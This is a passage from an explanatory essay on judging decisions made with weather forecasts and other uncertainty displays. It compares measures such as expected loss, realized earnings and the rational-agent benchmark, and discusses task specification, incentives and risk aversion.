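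Realized earnings depend so much on luck that they can reverse a ranking. In the third game at Penn State, the students who saw both the standard error and the freeze probability had the highest expected profit, at 9,630 tokens. But Roulston and colleagues report that these students finished with the least, an average of 3,670 tokens, compared with 5,530 for students who saw only a point forecast. Recruiting more students would not have fixed this, because everyone faced the same weather. Even with new weather in every game, one student from each group would have to play about 160 games before the 1,400-token advantage of seeing the standard error was twice as large as its margin of error.

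| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that follow the rule | How often people err toward risk or caution | How much each mistake costs |
| Crossover temperature | How far the switching point is from the best one | Inconsistent choices around that point |
| Expected loss | The average cost of all the mistakes | Whether people leaned toward risk or caution |
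| Realized earnings | What participants took home | Decision quality, unless there are very many nights |

Economists have argued about which kind of measure to use. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and people in experiments tend to bid more than the standard theory predicts. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that researchers should measure how much expected payoff the bidders lost rather than how far their bids were from the prediction. He concluded that, by that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the theory. Cox, Smith and Walker, in a comment with the same title, disputed this approach and noted that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

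Both kinds of measure are useful for forecasts. A small expected loss doesn't prove that people understood the rule, since breaking it may have lost them little money in the game. The same habit can lose them much more elsewhere. Someone who waits for a 40% chance before paying $1,000 for protection has an expected loss of at most about $200 a night when the penalty is $3,000. For a raisin grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.03, the same $1,000 protects against a loss of about $33,000, so doing nothing at a 39% chance of rain has an expected cost $12,000 higher than protecting.

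### What if people had ignored the forecast?

An expected loss is hard to judge without knowing how much the forecast could have helped. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares participants with two imaginary people. One knows the costs and how often the event happens overall, but ignores the display and always makes the choice that is better on average. The other uses the display perfectly. The difference between their expected scores is the value of the information, and the comparison shows how much of that value real participants obtain.

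Suppose the road company faces four kinds of night equally often, with a 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% chance of freezing. The average chance is 40%, so a manager who ignores the forecast should salt every night. The table shows the expected cost of salting every night, of using the forecast perfectly, and of the decisions of two managers who use it imperfectly.

| Chance of freezing | Ignores the forecast | Uses it perfectly | Salts only above 50% | Salts at 50% but not at 80% |
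|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,400 |
| **Average** | **$1,000** | **$725** | **$850** | **$1,075** |

The forecast is worth $275 a night. The manager who salts only above 50% saves $150 of that, or 55%. The manager who fails to salt at 80% would have done better without a forecast, although both managers choose correctly on three nights out of four.

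On the same scale, the forecasts in LeClerc and Joslyn's false-alarm experiment were worth at most $80 a night, because salting every night cost $1,000 and following the advice with the correct 20% cutoff had an expected cost of $920. Adding a probability to the advice saved students $59, nearly three-quarters of that value. But their choices still had an expected cost of $991, $9 less than salting every night, so they gained only 11% of the forecasts' possible value.

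Wu and colleagues reanalyzed two award-winning experiments. One was the bus study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people shown a dotplot with 50 dots scored about 97% of the best possible payoff by the end of the experiment. A rider who ignored the display and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen time would have scored 92%, 90% or 96%, depending on the scenario. The dotplot's 5-point advantage over a single arrival time is therefore large relative to the 10 points or less that a display could add, though small on a scale from 0 to 100.

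The ranking of the formats also changed when Wu and colleagues averaged over all forty decisions and scored each scenario separately. The original ranking used only the last decision and combined the scenarios. In the new ranking, the 60% sentence came first in two scenarios and the 85% sentence in the third, while the 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth. Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs, so their ranking does not simply replace the earlier one, but the dotplot's lead evidently depends on the scoring method.

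The other experiment, by Kale, Kay and Hullman in 2021, asked people whether they would pay $1 million in play money for a new player who would improve their fantasy sports team's chance of winning a $3.17 million award. Someone who ignored the charts could expect $1.57 million a round, and someone who used them perfectly could expect $1.77 million. Participants' decisions scored above $1.57 million and fairly close to $1.77 million. They did much worse at stating probabilities, and choices based on those stated probabilities would have scored lower than the choices they actually made.

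To find out why, Wu and colleagues separated two kinds of loss. People may fail to notice that two forecasts differ, or they may notice and still answer badly. If someone says 60% whenever the true chance is 80%, and 50% whenever it is 65%, anyone who knew the pattern could correct the wrong answers. The score after such a correction shows how much information people took from the forecasts. In the fantasy sports experiment, correcting the stated probabilities raised their score considerably, so people had learned a good deal from the charts but had trouble expressing it. In the bus experiment too, most of the loss came from choosing a poor time to leave, not from failing to tell the forecasts apart. This fits Qin's finding that people judged the chance of drought fairly well but chose the wrong probability at which to act.

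The correction is less useful in the salting game, because researchers can infer little about what a person believes from a choice between "salt" and "do not salt". They would also have to ask participants to estimate the chance of freezing.

People can earn a high share of the best possible score without benefiting from the display at all. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline, 2025), 704 people bid to sell an item against a computer, and the lowest bid won. Charts showed either the chance of winning at each bid or the expected profit. With the best chart, people earned about 64% of the optimal profit. Someone who ignored the charts and knew only how the computer usually bid would have earned more.

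### Did participants know what a good decision was?

All these scores assume that participants were trying to do what the researchers measured. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's choices biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer. Participants need to know the available actions, the possible outcomes, the score for each combination, and enough about the probabilities. Researchers should also judge choices by the same rule they use to pay participants. Otherwise participants may be solving a different problem from the one the researchers analyze.

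*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025) reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with advice from AI. In 39, the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten had at least one condition that gave participants enough information to find the best answer, and only seven consistently used the same rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions.

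These proportions do not carry over to weather experiments, most of which state the cost, the penalty and the bonus. But stating them may not be enough if the instructions also suggest another goal. Stokes and colleagues told participants that their job was to salt the roads when the temperature was at or below 32°F, and then paid them for saving money. A conscientious participant could understand this in several ways:

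| What the participant tries to do | When to start salting |
|---|---|
| Match the weather as often as possible | At a 50% chance of freezing |
| Keep as much money as possible | At 33% |
| Almost never leave an icy road unsalted | Perhaps at 10% |

A participant who matched the weather well would look risky in the analysis, and one determined to prevent ice would look cautious. The listeners in the first experiment, who switched at about 50%, behaved much like people trying to match the weather. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw plots or text had the same instructions but switched at about 28% to 39%. The wording may still have affected choices more in some formats than in others. A question before the game, such as which choice leaves more money on average at a 40% chance of ice, would show how many participants understood the goal.

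Hullman and colleagues do not object to comparing formats when the task is loosely defined. Researchers who assign people to formats at random can still conclude that a format changed people's choices, but they can't conclude that the choices were bad. Similarly, students who saw only "35°F" in the road-salting games could have reasoned perfectly and still chosen worse than those who saw "a 20% chance," because their forecast contained less information. Their worse results show that publishing the probability helps, but not that single temperatures make people irrational.

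Some researchers would reply that a fully specified task is less realistic. A city's road manager has to weigh accidents, complaints and overtime without a table that sets the penalty at $3,000, and an experiment that leaves the goal open lets people use the same kind of judgment. Jessica Hullman answers this objection in a 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*. She argues that people in an experiment do not have the goals they would have at work, so each person guesses differently at what the goal is, and there is no reason to think that the mixture of guesses resembles real behavior.

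Her answer is a convincing objection to calling people biased, but it doesn't make the specified task realistic. One reader of the post, who had studied patients whose condition suddenly worsens, pointed out that responses range from giving fluids to calling an emergency team. A road manager can likewise salt only the bridges or send a crew out at midnight to look. A game with two buttons shows whether people can follow the experimenter's priorities, but it doesn't reveal their own. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could first find out what people value in a real setting and then use those values to score a second experiment. Even so, they write, applying laboratory results to the world "will always be a leap of faith."

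### Small bonuses and missing feedback

Participants also need a reason to study the forecast. If the forecasts in the salting game by Stokes and colleagues were evenly spread, using them perfectly would leave about $3,100 of the game budget on average, while salting every night would leave nothing. Reading the forecasts was worth about 16 cents in real money, on top of a fixed payment of $3.60 for about 18 minutes of work. Participants did use them, since they finished with an average of $2,531 of the game budget in the first experiment and $1,737 in the second. In the bus experiment, using the display perfectly added only 4 to 28 cents over forty decisions. Wu and colleagues recommend lowering the guaranteed part of the payment so that the bonus depends more on using the display.

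Kayongo and colleagues followed this advice and set the bonus so that perfect bidding paid 35% more than ignoring the charts, yet their participants still fell below the lower standard. So when people make poor decisions for small payments, we can't safely assume that they would choose well with more money at stake.

Participants who never learn whether the road froze miss feedback that might help them correct a misunderstanding. But people can learn very little from one night's weather, since the better choice often turns out badly. Kayongo and colleagues made the feedback more informative by also showing people which costs their bids would have suited, but this did not significantly improve bidding. Feedback also makes results harder to summarize, because people may choose differently at the end than at the beginning. That may be one reason the dotplot did better in an analysis of the final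 bus decision than in an average over all forty.

### Could caution be the right choice?

Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably salt below the 33% threshold, but how far below depends on what money the person has in mind. Suppose a participant values money by its square root, which is near the middle of the range of risk aversion that Kayongo and colleagues cite from auction experiments. With B dollars left in the budget, the threshold becomes

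(√B − √(B − 1,000)) / (√B − √(B − 3,000)).

At this level of risk aversion, the threshold for switching is 32% with the full $12,000 budget, 27% with $4,000 left, and 18% with $3,000 left. In the second experiment by Stokes and colleagues, people who read the plain or hedged text switched at 24% and 21%, so that level of risk aversion could justify their caution only when the budget had nearly run out. If participants saw the bonus as a few cents added to even $100 of their own money, the threshold would stay at 33%.

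Caution is easier to defend if a participant imagines a real road. Someone who thinks an icy road does $5,000 of harm, whatever the instructions say, is right by their own values to salt at a 20% chance of ice, even though that choice is a mistake under the game's values.

People can also understand the odds clearly and still prefer certainty. Some of Kayongo and colleagues' participants said that they had recognized the best bid but bid lower to be surer of winning. In a follow-up with 240 people, the researchers trained participants on auctions in which each bid had a guaranteed payoff. In two of the three training programs, people reached about 70% of the optimal profit, but they fell back to about 60% when payoffs depended on chance again, roughly the same as untrained people.

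Researchers can measure such preferences directly. In *Let's Gamble*, Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley offered 300 people a series of choices between a lottery and a sure payment, with real bonuses, and described the odds in text or with one of five kinds of picture. For each lottery, they found the sure payment that a person considered equally good. For a risk-neutral person, this would equal the lottery's average payout, and people who saw icon arrays came closest to that. People who saw triangles typically valued the lottery at about 66% more than its average payout. Bancilhon and colleagues decline to name a best picture, because whether people should be risk-neutral depends on the situation. If participants played a few such lotteries before the salting game, with the same stakes, researchers could estimate each person's own threshold and score their decisions against it.
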